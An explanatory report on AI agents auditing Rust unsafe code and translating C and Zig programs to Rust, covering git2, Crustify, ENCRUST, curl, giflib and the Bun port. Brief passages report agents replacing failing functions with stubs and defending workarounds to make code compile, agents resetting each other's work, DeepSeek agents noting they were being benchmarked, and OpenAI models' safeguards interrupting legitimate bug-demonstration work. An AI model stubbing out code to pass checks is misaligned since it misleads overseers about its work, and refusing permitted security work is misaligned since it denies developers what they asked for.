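The 837 findings came down to 116 distinct defects, 36 of them undefined behaviour, because the audits found many of the same ones. The judge read the findings without running any code. A second model also rated none false in a random sample of 50, and when agents reran the 33 test programs in that sample, 31 gave the stated result. Both judging models came from Anthropic, one of them was also under study, and no person graded the findings. The best independent evidence is that maintainers of other libraries have so far rejected none of the findings that Momeu and Sen reported from later audits.

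Some agents also copied existing reports. The public issue tracker for `git2` already contained reports from the team's earlier audits, and one DeepSeek audit only restated known issues. Momeu and Sen therefore compared setups by the number of defects that weren't yet public, and the study found 51 such defects. In 15 of the 18 DeepSeek audits, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was taking part in a benchmark.

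When not told what to look for, both models reported memory errors, wrong behaviour, panics and leaks. They almost never checked whether the documentation of an unsafe function lists everything a caller must guarantee. When instructed to check this, they found at most three such defects per audit. They demonstrated six of these defects with a program, and four of the six concerned the same omission. They did better when told to look for unnecessary unsafe code. One audit with Claude Opus 5.5 removed 85 uses of `unsafe`, and the library still built and passed its tests.

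Their evidence was often poor. Momeu and Sen considered a finding ready for a maintainer if it described one real defect, didn't repeat another finding, was fully supported by its evidence, and included the output of an actual run. The table shows how often findings met these criteria, and how many new defects the three audits of each setup found.

| Model and instructions | New defects per audit | Findings ready for a maintainer |
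|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, none | 15, 19, 28 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, all | 12, 18, 16 | 81% |
| DeepSeek, none | 18, 0, 14 | 31% |
| DeepSeek, the rules only | 2, 7, 9 | 78% |
| DeepSeek, a target of 25 findings only | 30, 30, 22 | 35% |
| DeepSeek, all | 14, 20, 18 | 74% |

Without instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 stored a report from a sanitizer or Miri for 3 of its 99 findings, although it could have run these tools at any time. Stating the rules largely fixed this for both models but didn't help them find more defects. DeepSeek tended to find fewer when it had only the rules.

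The agents also stopped every audit before using up its budget. A target number of findings made DeepSeek continue for longer, but not Claude Opus 5.5, which filed about 30 findings without one. When Momeu and Sen asked that model for at least 60, it filed 26 and stopped after 16 minutes. Each audit stopped in a different place. Of the 51 new defects, 15 turned up in only one of the 24 audits, so several short audits will probably find more defects than a single long one.

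Others who use models to audit Rust code also avoid weak reports by accepting only errors that have been demonstrated. *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code* (Davidoff, 2026) reports dozens of problems found in widely used libraries with GPT-5.5 and a simple prompt. The model had to write a test that triggers the suspected error, and Davidoff discarded the suspicion if Miri found nothing wrong. For code that Miri can't run, Davidoff uses sanitizers, which filter out fewer false reports. The most serious problem found was an out-of-bounds write in an image decoder. Davidoff had fuzzed that code before, but the error appears only on 32-bit machines with extremely large images. A project described on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) likewise discards or downgrades any candidate without a working proof of concept, and says that findings based only on reading the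 code are where most AI-assisted security work "turns into noise".

The *git2* results suggest that this filter also discards real bugs. In 231 findings, a report identified a defect only by reading the code, though a sanitizer or Miri had confirmed the same defect in at least one other audit. The judge rated all 231 findings real. The filter is still worthwhile for maintainers, because they can run a test program much faster than they can check an argument, and they can later use the same program to test a repair.

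### Bugs in 16 libraries and the Linux kernel

Momeu and Sen then audited 16 Rust libraries, each downloaded between 8.9 million and 1.5 billion times. Most wrap C or C++ code, including the encryption library OpenSSL, the database SQLite and the JavaScript engine V8. They found 225 undefined-behaviour bugs. For 202 of these, the program that demonstrates the bug contains no unsafe code.

| What goes wrong | Bugs |
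|---|---|
| The interface trusts a length, index, pointer or other value that it should check | 66 |
| A reference outlives its memory, or C keeps a pointer to a value that Rust has moved or freed | 60 |
| Threads share or exchange data that isn't safe for this | 23 |
| References overlap in a way that Rust forbids | 21 |
| C calls back into Rust at a moment when the data is gone or in use | 14 |
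| Other causes | 41 |

The audits also found 36 unsafe functions with incomplete safety documentation and 23 cases in which a wrapper behaved differently from the library it wraps. The audits cost about $5 per finding, not counting one library for which the researchers had no cost data.

An audit of the Linux kernel's Rust code took an hour and three quarters and found 11 more bugs of undefined behaviour. The agent chose the kernel's own test tools, and its address sanitizer confirmed eight of the bugs. Each bug occurs only when kernel code uses an interface in a particular way, and the audit did not show that an ordinary program could trigger any of them.

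The same caution applies to the other bugs. An attacker usually controls the data a program receives but not the calls it makes, so an application that never calls `auth_methods` twice in the harmful order isn't vulnerable to that bug. The 21 forbidden overlaps don't corrupt memory with today's compilers. But these bugs show that a program can meet every requirement of safe Rust and still have undefined behaviour.

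By late November, maintainers had fixed 26 of the 83 findings that Momeu and Sen reported, and the other 57 were open. Independent fixes had eliminated another 30 findings, and 120 had not yet been reported. A person checked each report before sending it.

The repairs show how much the right solution depends on the library. In `git2`, the type `Diff`, which represents the differences between two versions of a project, was labeled `Send`, so safe code could move it to another thread. But a `Diff` keeps a hidden pointer to its repository, which the first thread could still be using. ThreadSanitizer, which detects data races, reported one in each of ten runs, while the program finished normally without it. The maintainers removed the label, which prevents the race at compile time but also breaks any program that moves a `Diff` between threads, even if it did so harmlessly.

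In the OpenSSL wrapper, an object kept a pointer to a certificate after Rust had freed the certificate, and a later call wrote to that memory. The maintainers fixed this without requiring changes to existing programs by clearing the pointer when the object finished its work, so the later call now returns an error. A model that proposes such repairs has to choose between a fix that leaves existing programs unchanged and one that lets the compiler rule out the error, and a sanitizer can't determine which is better.

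### Writing new interfaces with Crustify

The agents that audited these libraries are part of a system that also writes such libraries. Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues (2026) used it in *Crustify*, mainly with Claude Opus 5.5, to wrap parts of the C library behind `git2` and of the video software FFmpeg.

Much of the work is finding out which code owns each piece of memory, because C seldom declares it. For example, the FFmpeg function `av_dict_set` stores text in a dictionary and, depending on a flag, either takes ownership of the caller's text or leaves it with the caller. A single safe Rust function with the same parameters would be wrong in one of these cases. Crustify therefore creates two versions, one that takes ownership of the text and one that borrows it, so the compiler can check both.

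An agent first traces every path on which the C code stores, passes on or frees a pointer. It then writes the wrapper with ready-made building blocks, such as an owner that always calls the correct C function to free its object. These building blocks never create an ordinary Rust reference to memory that C might also change, which rules out most forbidden overlaps. Other agents review the wrapper before any further code builds on it.

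Each group of wrapped functions gets four kinds of tests:

- **Equivalence tests** run the C function and its Rust wrapper on equivalent inputs and compare the results, a form of differential testing.
- **Safe-use tests** contain no unsafe code and try to cause undefined behaviour through the public interface. Some are programs that the compiler must reject.
- **Unsafe-use tests** call each public unsafe function while respecting the conditions in its documentation.
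- **Unit tests** check internal functions.

The tests run under several sanitizers, including BorrowSanitizer, an experimental tool that checks Rust's rules on overlapping references even when C code is involved. Miri cannot run tests that call C, so it can run only 29% of the Git tests and 26% of the FFmpeg tests.

Crustify wrapped about 42% of the public interface of both Git and FFmpeg. This cost $2,308 for Git and $2,120 for FFmpeg, and one developer supervised both. The tests executed about 99% of the lines in the new Rust code.

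Even so, the reviewing agents found 8 cases of undefined behaviour in the Git wrapper and 13 in the FFmpeg wrapper, and a test program confirmed each. Safe code could trigger ten of the 21. In one, a program could insert an object identifier in the newer, longer format into a repository that used the shorter one, and the C code then wrote past the end of a buffer. The corrected wrapper rejects the identifier. Six of the FFmpeg cases were arithmetic overflows in the original C code, so the model that wrote the wrapper did not cause them.

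High test coverage gives little protection against such bugs. In `ssh2`, a single call can execute every line of `auth_methods` without error, because the fault arises from a combination of two calls. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, so a test suite can include only a few.

### Why models find these faults and also write them

Claude Opus 5.5 found undefined behaviour in `git2` without any guidance, and it also wrote most of the wrapper code in which reviewers later found undefined behaviour. Both can be true because an auditor needs to find only one program that breaks the interface, while a developer writing the interface has to rule out every such program, including ones that use it in an unexpected order. The compiler can't help much with either task, because the broken rule usually exists only in the C code or its documentation.

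People make the same mistakes. Momeu and colleagues ran Crustify's reviewer agents on `git2`, which volunteers have developed for years. The agents covered 19 of its 64 source files in 1.4 hours, for $44, and found 25 defects that safe code could trigger. This doesn't establish that the model writes safer wrappers than people do, because the two wrappers cover different parts of the C interface. The agents also checked Crustify's code in small portions as it was written, whereas they audited part of `git2` as a finished library.

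It does suggest that a model that writes or repairs unsafe code should not be the only one to check it, and that the check should include trying to break the code with new programs. A fresh session of the same model may be enough. In 42 of Crustify's 106 review sessions, the reviewer was the same model as the author, though the published results don't separate its findings from those of other models. Some models refuse such work. Momeu and colleagues stopped using OpenAI's models because the models' safeguards kept interrupting agents that were writing programs to demonstrate memory errors.

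As with Miri, an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that an interface is sound. Repeated audits of `git2` had at most half of their new findings in common. Ruling out undefined behaviour for every permitted use requires a proof. Tools such as Kani exist for this, but they take considerably more effort for each function.

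## Translating C programs into Rust

A safe wrapper around a C library leaves the C code in place, along with any memory errors in it. Translating the library into Rust replaces that code. This counts as repair because safe Rust can't express most memory errors: either the compiler rejects them, or the program panics where the C version would have corrupted memory. The following C code reads a list of colours:

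```c
char *colours[50];
for (int k = 0; k < count; k++) {
    char text[32];
    scanf("%s", text);
    colours[k] = text;
}
```

Every entry of `colours` points to `text`, a buffer that ceases to exist at the end of each round of the loop. A C compiler accepts this, and the list usually ends up showing the last colour `count` times. The code is a faulty variant of an example in *AdaTrans*. There the C program copies each word correctly, but a language model's first Rust version stores references instead, roughly like this:

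```rust
let mut colours: Vec<&str> = Vec::new();
for _ in 0..count {
    let mut entry = String::new();
    io::stdin().read_line(&mut entry).unwrap();
    colours.push(entry.trim());
}
```

The Rust compiler rejects this because `entry` doesn't live long enough. The right repair is to declare the list as `Vec<String>` and push `entry.trim().to_string()`, so that the list owns its text. Because Rust's strings and vectors grow as needed, this version also avoids two other errors in the C code, which overruns its arrays if a word has more than 31 characters or if there are more than 50 words.

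But the translation introduces a difference that no compiler will report. `scanf` reads one word at a time, while `read_line` reads a whole line. If the input is `red green` on one line, the C program reads two colours and the Rust program reads one. A similar error occurred in one of AdaTrans's runs, when a translated program tried to read the line `3 3 3` as a single number and panicked.

### Translation by fixed rules

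C2Rust, a tool from the companies Immunant and Galois, parses a C program into a syntax tree and converts each construct by rule. Take a function that writes a number into an array:

```c
void set(int *a, int i) { a[i] = 7; }
```

C2Rust's version looks essentially like this:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn set(mut a: *mut libc::c_int, mut i: libc::c_int) {
    *a.offset(i as isize) = 7 as libc::c_int;
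}
```

The raw pointer `a` doesn't store the array's length, so a write past the end of the array still overwrites whatever lies there. The translation keeps the behaviour of the C code, including its memory errors, but it is useful as a starting point. Galois' *Using GPT-4 to Assist in C to Rust Translation* points out that programmers can rewrite such code gradually and run the unit tests after each change.

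C2Rust is very reliable within these limits. *AdaTrans* tested it on 104 small C programs. For 100 of them, the output compiled and passed every test. The other four used C features with no direct Rust equivalent, such as functions defined inside other functions. But 98% of the generated lines were unsafe.

*ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools that also use rules, in their case to remove some of this unsafe code. Laertes turns raw pointers into references and uses the compiler to find out where that works. Crown infers which pointers own their memory. CRustS applies 220 rewriting rules, 22 of which preserve behaviour only approximately. These tools handle only the patterns their designers anticipated. They can't replace pointer arithmetic with an ordinary loop over a list, for example, because that requires knowing what the arithmetic is for.

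### Direct translation with a repair loop

A language model can often work out what C code is for and write what a Rust programmer would have written. It can also guess wrong. AdaTrans handles this with the following loop:

1. The model translates the whole C file.
2. AdaTrans compiles the result and, if that succeeds, runs it on two or three example inputs.
3. It classifies any failure as a syntax or naming error, an ownership error, wrong output, or something else.
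4. It looks up the compiler's error code in a table of 517 codes and adds the matching repair advice to the prompt.
5. It sets the model's temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, and asks for a new version. The temperature is 0.1 for syntax errors, 0.5 for ownership errors and 1.2 for wrong output.

The loop runs for up to 20 rounds. The temperatures reflect the idea that a missing import has few possible fixes, while a wrong algorithm may need a different approach. In single runs, AdaTrans solved 84.6% of the problems with these settings, 74.0% with a temperature of 1.2 throughout and 67.3% with the order reversed. The 84.6% is the best of three runs, which averaged 81.1%, so the real differences are probably smaller.

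| Method | Compiles | Passes all tests | Unsafe lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | 96.2% | 96.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one attempt | 57.0% | 25.2% | under 0.1% |
| AdaTrans | 95.5% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |

*AdaTrans* attributes the near-absence of unsafe code in its translations to its repair advice, but the same model also wrote almost no unsafe code in a single attempt. The advice did improve correctness, since removing it lowered the average share of problems solved from 81.1% to 71.2%.

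PtrTrans, a tool that analyses the C pointers and gives the model information on which ones own memory, produced code that compiled for 94% of the same problems but was correct for only 11%. It was designed for larger projects, which may have put it at a disadvantage here.

A few example inputs are also a weak test. In one AdaTrans run, 97 programs passed the examples, but nine of them failed the full set of 10 to 200 inputs per problem.

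*SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from repair on a larger collection of 2,653 C programs. Repair raised the success rate of GPT-4o, the best of the six models tested, from 54% to 80%, but some classes of C vulnerability persisted in the translated Rust. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) presents Rustine, which translates whole repositories. When a translation failed some of its tests, developers using Rustine as a debugging aid took 4.5 hours on average to complete it.

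The usual benchmark for translating whole projects is CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C repositories. Each comes with tests and a hand-written safe Rust interface that the translation has to fit, so a tool can't succeed by passing raw pointers as C2Rust does. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 15% of the tasks without repair and 37% with it.

Those scores date from spring 2025, and newer models do much better. The experiment on early compiler feedback described above left out the projects that its strongest models could already solve without help.

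### Replacing unsafe code piece by piece

Hybrid systems start with C2Rust's output and have a model replace it in small portions. Nitin, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *C2SAFERRUST*, introduced an early one. Its weak point is that a safer function usually takes different types of arguments, so every function that calls it has to change too. ENCRUST, published in April 2026, avoids this by splitting each function in two. Here is an example from Sim and colleagues, slightly shortened:

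```rust
fn quotearg_safe(name: &CStr, count: &mut c_int) {
    let s = name.to_str().unwrap_or("");
    *count += s.chars().filter(|c| *c == '"').count() as c_int;
}

unsafe extern "C" fn quotearg(name: *const c_char, count: *mut c_int) {
    let name = CStr::from_ptr(name);
    let count = &mut *count;
    quotearg_safe(name, count)
}
```

The first function counts the quotation marks in a text and contains no unsafe code. The second is a wrapper that keeps the old name and the old pointer types, so existing callers still work. ENCRUST proceeds as follows:

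1. C2Rust translates the whole program into unsafe Rust.
2. For each data structure that contains pointers, GPT-4o writes a safe counterpart.
3. GPT-4o replaces the functions one at a time, starting with those that call no others. After each replacement, ENCRUST compiles the whole program and runs all the tests. After five failures it restores the unsafe version.
4. A rule-based step removes the wrappers and moves their conversions into the callers, again with a test after each change.
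5. An agent that can edit the entire program works on what is left, such as global variables that many files use.

Mixing translated and untranslated code can introduce a use-after-free in the second step. If the safe Rust function took ownership of the C data, Rust would free that memory when the function ended, while an untranslated function might still be using it. ENCRUST therefore instructs the model to always copy the data, but only the tests enforce this.

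Compilation and testing can also miss errors in calls made through untyped pointers. A program can store a function's address as an untyped pointer, for example with `quotearg as *const ()`, and call the function through it later. If the fourth step changes the types of the function's arguments, the cast still compiles because the pointer carries no type information. The later call passes its arguments in the old form, which is undefined behaviour. No test reveals this unless it makes that call. ENCRUST searches the source code for such casts and leaves the functions concerned to the agent.

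The `quotearg` example appears to contain an ordinary translation error. `to_str` accepts only valid UTF-8, the most common text encoding, and `unwrap_or("")` replaces anything else with an empty string. On Linux, a file name may contain almost any bytes. If a name is in an older encoding, this function counts no quotation marks, whereas C code that examines each byte would find them. Counting over `name.to_bytes()` would fix the error, but a test suite that uses only plain English names would never detect it.

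Sim and colleagues tested the system on seven programs from GNU Coreutils (the basic Linux commands) and eight libraries, totaling 197,706 lines of C. The libraries had no tests, so the researchers generated 1,000 inputs for each by fuzzing.

| System | Functions whose translation compiled (Coreutils / libraries) | Unsafe lines left, Coreutils | Unsafe lines left, libraries | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
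| C2Rust | not applicable | 50,668 | 87,501 | 100% |
| C2SaferRust | 66.0% / 56.1% | 38,947 | 67,212 | 100% |
| ENCRUST | 96.4% / 95.1% | 25,724 | 60,190 | 100% |

ENCRUST removed 38% of the unsafe lines overall, compared with 23% for C2SaferRust. A function can compile and still contain unsafe code, so the compile rates make ENCRUST's translation look more complete than it is.

The perfect test results are weak evidence of correctness. ENCRUST discards any change that fails a test, so its output always passes those tests. Sim and colleagues used the same inputs to accept changes and to score the result, and the AdaTrans run shows that programs can fail on inputs not used for repair. The tests also reached only 314 of the 1,210 Coreutils functions and 631 of the 1,156 library functions.

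### Testing whether two programs behave alike

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so developers rely on partial checks. The easiest is to run an existing test suite. A few projects have very thorough ones, but most C projects do not. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Willison (2026) quotes Andreas Kling, who used coding agents to port parts of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine to Rust. Kling decided what to port himself, and he started with the engine because of the extensive tests in test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript.

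Differential fuzzing generates inputs, runs the C program and its Rust translation on each one, and compares the results, without needing expected outputs written in advance. Runtime Verification, a company that sells software verification, rewrote a parser from the Linux kernel in safe Rust and compared the two versions field by field. The fuzzer found one mismatch. After the company fixed it, 54,019 runs produced no differences and covered 93% of the possible jumps between blocks of code (edges).

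If those inputs had been independent random samples, probably fewer than about 1 in 18,000 inputs of the same kind would produce a difference. But fuzzers don't sample independently, and an attacker looks for the rare inputs that produce a difference. The fuzzer also compares only the outputs its developers selected, which may not include memory use or the order of writes to disk.

Memory errors are a particular problem for this method. When Sim and colleagues generated their inputs, they discarded all those that crashed the C program, since a crash provides no output to compare. But these inputs are the reason people want a translation. On them, the Rust version might return an error, panic or continue with a wrong result, and the comparison can't show which.

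Symbolic methods reason about many inputs at once. VERT, one of the systems that Sim and colleagues review, compiles the C program to WebAssembly, a portable low-level format, and converts that to Rust by rule to produce a faithful reference version. It then compares a model's more readable translation with the reference, partly by bounded model checking, which considers all inputs but only up to a fixed limit, such as a number of loop iterations. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool in development that is meant to verify equivalence even for multithreaded programs. Such results depend on assumptions about everything outside the program. For example, HEIMDALL's formal comparison assumed that every call to the kernel succeeds.

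All these methods use the C program as the standard of correctness, so they accept a translation that copies a logic bug and reject one that fixes it. Whether the bug should be fixed depends on the function's callers. For example, a C function might accept 31 February as a date and return 3 March. This is arguably a bug, but a stricter Rust version would break a billing program that relies on it.

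Undefined behaviour makes the question harder. Suppose a C program reads one byte past the end of a buffer, and that byte has always happened to be zero. The program works for its users, but it has no defined behaviour for a translation to preserve, and a safe Rust version would panic. The blogger kirancodes calls C-to-Rust translation "fundamentally ill-formed", and in cases like this the code alone doesn't determine the right answer, so somebody has to choose the intended behaviour. Runtime Verification marked and documented every place where its Rust parser departs from the C, so a reviewer can at least check those choices.

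### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google's security team used AI translation and differential fuzzing to replace giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images, with a Rust version. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents this as a way to deal with memory errors in C and C++ dependencies, the outside libraries a program uses. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the team automated the migration and that the Rust version remained compatible and kept the original's performance. The project also showed that AI translations need continuing human oversight.

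An image library is a good candidate for translation into Rust. It often handles files from strangers, so a memory error in it is dangerous, and its output is pixels, which are easy to compare between versions. But a fuzzer can only show that two versions differ. For example, if a damaged file contains more pixels than its header specifies, one version might ignore the extra pixels and show the picture, while the other rejects the file. Both behaviors are memory-safe, so a person has to decide which one users need.

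DARPA, the US military's research agency, wants to automate this translation through its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust). *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's work for the programme. Intel aims to improve decoding, the step in which a model turns its predictions into text, and to test equivalence at scale.

### The curl rewrites and Stenberg's objection

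In autumn 2026, AI agents produced at least two Rust versions of curl, a program and library that a vast number of applications use to transfer data. The more recent one, from November, reportedly cost $8,600. The agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, argues in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026) that writing the code once was never the hard part. The agents could do it because curl already had working code, good documentation and thousands of tests, which together amount to a complete specification. While they worked, the curl project merged over 300 changes, including more than 200 bug fixes that the rewrites lack. Users also depend on curl's record of keeping its interfaces stable for decades, which a newcomer would need decades to match.

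Stenberg also doubts that Rust would help much. Of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed so far in 2026, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14, or 17%.

Stenberg concedes that the rewrites could keep up with curl by converting its changes, about 11 a day. The first translation cost less than five cents per line of C, so the model's work would be cheap, but review would be expensive because a person reading 200 lines an hour would need 1,700 hours to read the Rust version once. IFP, a think tank that favours large-scale translation of critical C code, also considers human review the main bottleneck now.

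One reader told Stenberg that fourteen fewer vulnerabilities in less than a year would also be a considerable benefit. The reader added that unsafe languages discourage developers from trying new features. Stenberg disagreed, saying that developers' confidence comes from good architecture, tests and tools, which curl has.

The other 67 vulnerabilities are a stronger argument for Stenberg's side, because a faithful translation would have copied them and could have added more. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that Ubuntu's Rust versions of basic commands such as `cp` and `rm` drew 44 security advisories, none of them for memory bugs. Google's Android data also supports his side, because it shows that vulnerabilities become rarer as code ages, and a complete rewrite makes all the code new. Rust more than compensates for this with memory errors, but it offers much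 less protection against other mistakes.

Stenberg's objection is therefore strongest for a project like curl, which has an active team, thorough tests and relatively few memory errors. It is weaker for giflib, because the GIF format hasn't changed since 1989 and a translation won't fall behind as quickly. Many other critical libraries have almost nobody working on their security, as IFP points out, and their users can't expect 200 bug fixes a month. The objection is also much weaker when a project's own developers switch to Rust, as Ladybird's did for parts of its JavaScript engine and Bun's did for their whole runtime, because the people who fix the bugs also move to the new code.

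## The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Its creator began writing it in 2021 in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In May 2026, AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig (not counting comments) into Rust in 11 days. The port is the largest documented case of models repairing code until Rust's borrow checker accepts it.

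Most of the details come from *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a post by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), who has an interest in how the port looks. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Sumner discloses all of this at the top of the post.

### The bugs behind the decision

Sumner lists 13 bugs fixed in the last Zig version: four use-after-frees, two out-of-bounds accesses, a double free, a race condition and five memory leaks. One use-after-free works like the earlier growing-vector example. Bun kept its open HTTP/2 streams in a table and held a pointer to one while it called a user's JavaScript function. If that function opened another stream, the table could grow and move, leaving Bun with a pointer to freed memory. The team already ran its tests with AddressSanitizer on every commit.

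Bun's plan for the rewrite, quoted in *TWiR quote of the week* on the Rust users' forum, counted 108 such bugs. About 88 were in Zig code, and 75 would not compile in a language with a borrow checker and automatic clean-up. Rust doesn't actually reject leaks, but its automatic clean-up prevents most of them, whereas a Zig programmer has to request clean-up wherever it is needed.

The estimate also assumes safe Rust, not a translation that keeps Zig's raw pointers.

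### The procedure

Sumner chose a mechanical translation, with the same architecture and nearly the same lines, and left the conversion to idiomatic Rust for later. The work went as follows:

1. **Porting guide.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide.
2. **Table of lifetimes.** Agents examined every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it, and proposed a lifetime for each field that was hard to express in Rust. Two reviewing agents checked each proposal.
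3. **Trial.** Agents translated three files, and reviewers compared them with the originals.
4. **Translation.** Up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files, at a peak of 1,300 lines a minute. Two agents reviewed every change and another applied their corrections. None of the code worked yet.
5. **Compilation.** Sumner split the program into about 100 crates, Rust's units of compilation. Once agents had removed circular dependencies between these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents used them as a work queue.
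6. **First runs.** The program compiled but panicked as soon as it started. Agents collected the crash reports for each of Bun's commands and fixed them.
7. **Tests.** Agents fixed failing tests, first on one machine and then on Bun's automated test servers, where the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

Sumner merged the port on 14 May, when all tests passed on every platform. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million assertions. The team had not skipped or deleted any tests. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on both versions and served as a partial check that the two behave alike.

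Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, quotes the guide, which runs to about 600 lines. One rule covers the case where a line-by-line translation would create two overlapping mutable references. The agent should copy the value it needs, end the borrow and borrow again. It must not use a raw pointer merely to silence the borrow checker. Here is a small example of code that the compiler rejects:

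```rust
let item = &mut items[i];
item.total = items.len();
```

The second line reads `items` while `item` still holds a mutable borrow of it. Following the guide, an agent would write:

```rust
let total = items.len();
let item = &mut items[i];
item.total = total;
```

RustAssistant recompiles after every edit. Bun's port had dozens of agents on one machine, which made compiling that often too slow, so its workflow ran the compiler once per crate, sorted the errors by file and divided them among the agents. The agents then fixed their share without compiling again. According to Orosz, this stage took from midnight to 11:30 a.m., an average of more than 20 errors a minute. Sumner doesn't say how many of the 16,000 errors concerned borrowing.

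At Anthropic's public prices, the work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. That is more than six times the price per line of the curl translation described above. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed or added anything else.

### Stubs and other false starts

When Sumner told the agents to get all the crates to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with stubs and writing suspiciously long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification and to have the code fixed instead. The stubs and long comments stopped within a few hours.

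The rule is clever because reviewers can apply it without understanding the function, but it only catches stubs with a comment justifying them. A stub without one is found only if it fails a test or a reviewer notices it.

Running so many agents at once caused other problems. Two minutes into the translation, agents were undoing one another's work. One set aside uncommitted changes, another restored them, and a third reset the shared files. Sumner banned every version-control command except committing a specific file. Later, Bun's stress tests, some of which write gigabytes to disk or start 10,000 processes, crashed the machine several times.

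### The regressions

By July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions from the port. Sumner attributes most of them to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, and describes four in detail.

| Code | In Zig | After the port | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call inside an assertion | Always ran | Ran only in debug builds | Live reloading of some React pages broke |
| Reading 16-bit text | Ignored a leftover byte | Panicked on a leftover byte | Reading certain files stopped the process |
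| List of long file names | Large blocks, no bounds check on macOS and Linux | Small blocks, bounds check | Bun halted on large projects |
| Colour markers in messages | Replaced before the program inserted other text | Replaced afterwards | Bun printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr` |

In the first case, Bun's development server has to add a file to a graph so that it can reload the file later. The Zig code did this inside an assertion that also checked the file's position (shortened here):

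```zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(source, false) == expected);
```

The Rust translation looks almost identical:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(&source, false)? == expected);
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates its argument. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro that does nothing in release builds, the optimised versions that users install. There the program skipped the check and the insertion along with it. The compiler had no reason to object, and the feature worked whenever a developer tried it in a debug build. One repair is to move the call out:

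```rust
let index = graph.insert_stale(&source, false)?;
debug_assert!(index == expected);
```

Comparing the two programs line by line doesn't help much with such a fault, because the lines match. Rust's linter offers a better defence, an experimental rule against assertions that change data.

The fault in the list of file names combined a new mistake with an old one. Bun stores long file names in a global list that adds further blocks when it is full. The Zig code gave each block room for 2,048 names. The port left a placeholder of 64, with a comment calling it a stand-in until a later phase. In outline, the code that adds a block does this:

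```rust
const BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;     // 2,048 in the Zig version
let mut ptrs = [None; 4095];      // valid indices are 0 to 4094
ptrs[used] = Some(block);         // panics when `used` reaches 4095
```

With 8,192 names in the first part of the list, the Rust version's limit is 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names, which some real projects exceeded. The Zig version's limit was 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048, or about 8.4 million, so presumably nobody had noticed that the code could go one step past the end of the array. The Rust version stopped when this happened, but the macOS and Linux builds of the Zig version had no bounds checks and would have silently overwritten whatever lay next to the array.

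Halting is the safer failure, and it led the team to a bug that the Zig version had hidden. But Bun had handled these projects without trouble before the port, and afterwards it crashed on them. The placeholder was also the kind of small stub that the reviewers were supposed to reject, but it got past them, the compiler and more than a million assertions.

The bug with the leftover byte could have been more serious. Bun's `Blob.text()` panicked if a file began with the marker for 16-bit text and then had an odd number of bytes. A server that called this function on uploaded files would have stopped whenever someone sent such a file.

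### Undefined behaviour in safe code

Days after the merge, a GitHub issue reported that a program without any unsafe code could cause undefined behaviour through Bun's new Rust code. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the demonstration, which works roughly like this:

```rust
let bytes: Box<[u8]> = Box::from(*b"main.js");
let path = PathString::init(&bytes);
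drop(bytes);
println!("{:?}", path.slice());
```

`PathString` stores the address and length of a piece of text but not its lifetime, so the borrow checker doesn't connect `path` with `bytes`. The third line frees the text, and `slice` then uses an unsafe block to build a reference to the freed memory.

According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a proposed fix marked `init` as unsafe, which makes callers responsible for keeping the text in memory. Giving `PathString` a lifetime parameter would let the compiler reject the program above, but it would require changes wherever Bun stores a path for longer than the compiler can track.

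The demonstration doesn't show that Bun ever used `PathString` in this order. The Zig code also depended on callers using it correctly. But Zig doesn't guarantee that such functions are safe to call, so the port turned a convention among Bun's developers into a false guarantee. Bae found such mistakes in Rust's standard library too.

Bun's team started using Miri that same week. *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026) reports that Miri ran on selected crates written purely in Rust, under Tree Borrows, an experimental set of rules for overlapping references. The same change fixed a serious case of forbidden overlap in a collection called `HiveArray`. Miri could have reported the `PathString` error only if a test had freed the text too early.

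The team also patched 36 reachable security issues that week, according to *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). It is unclear how many came from the port and how many from the Zig code.

### The audit of 13,365 unsafe blocks

On 21 May, Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit of the port, which counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. About 9,300 of them, or 70%, could become safe code. The other 4,000 or so would have to stay unsafe, largely because Bun calls C and C++ libraries such as JavaScriptCore, its JavaScript engine.

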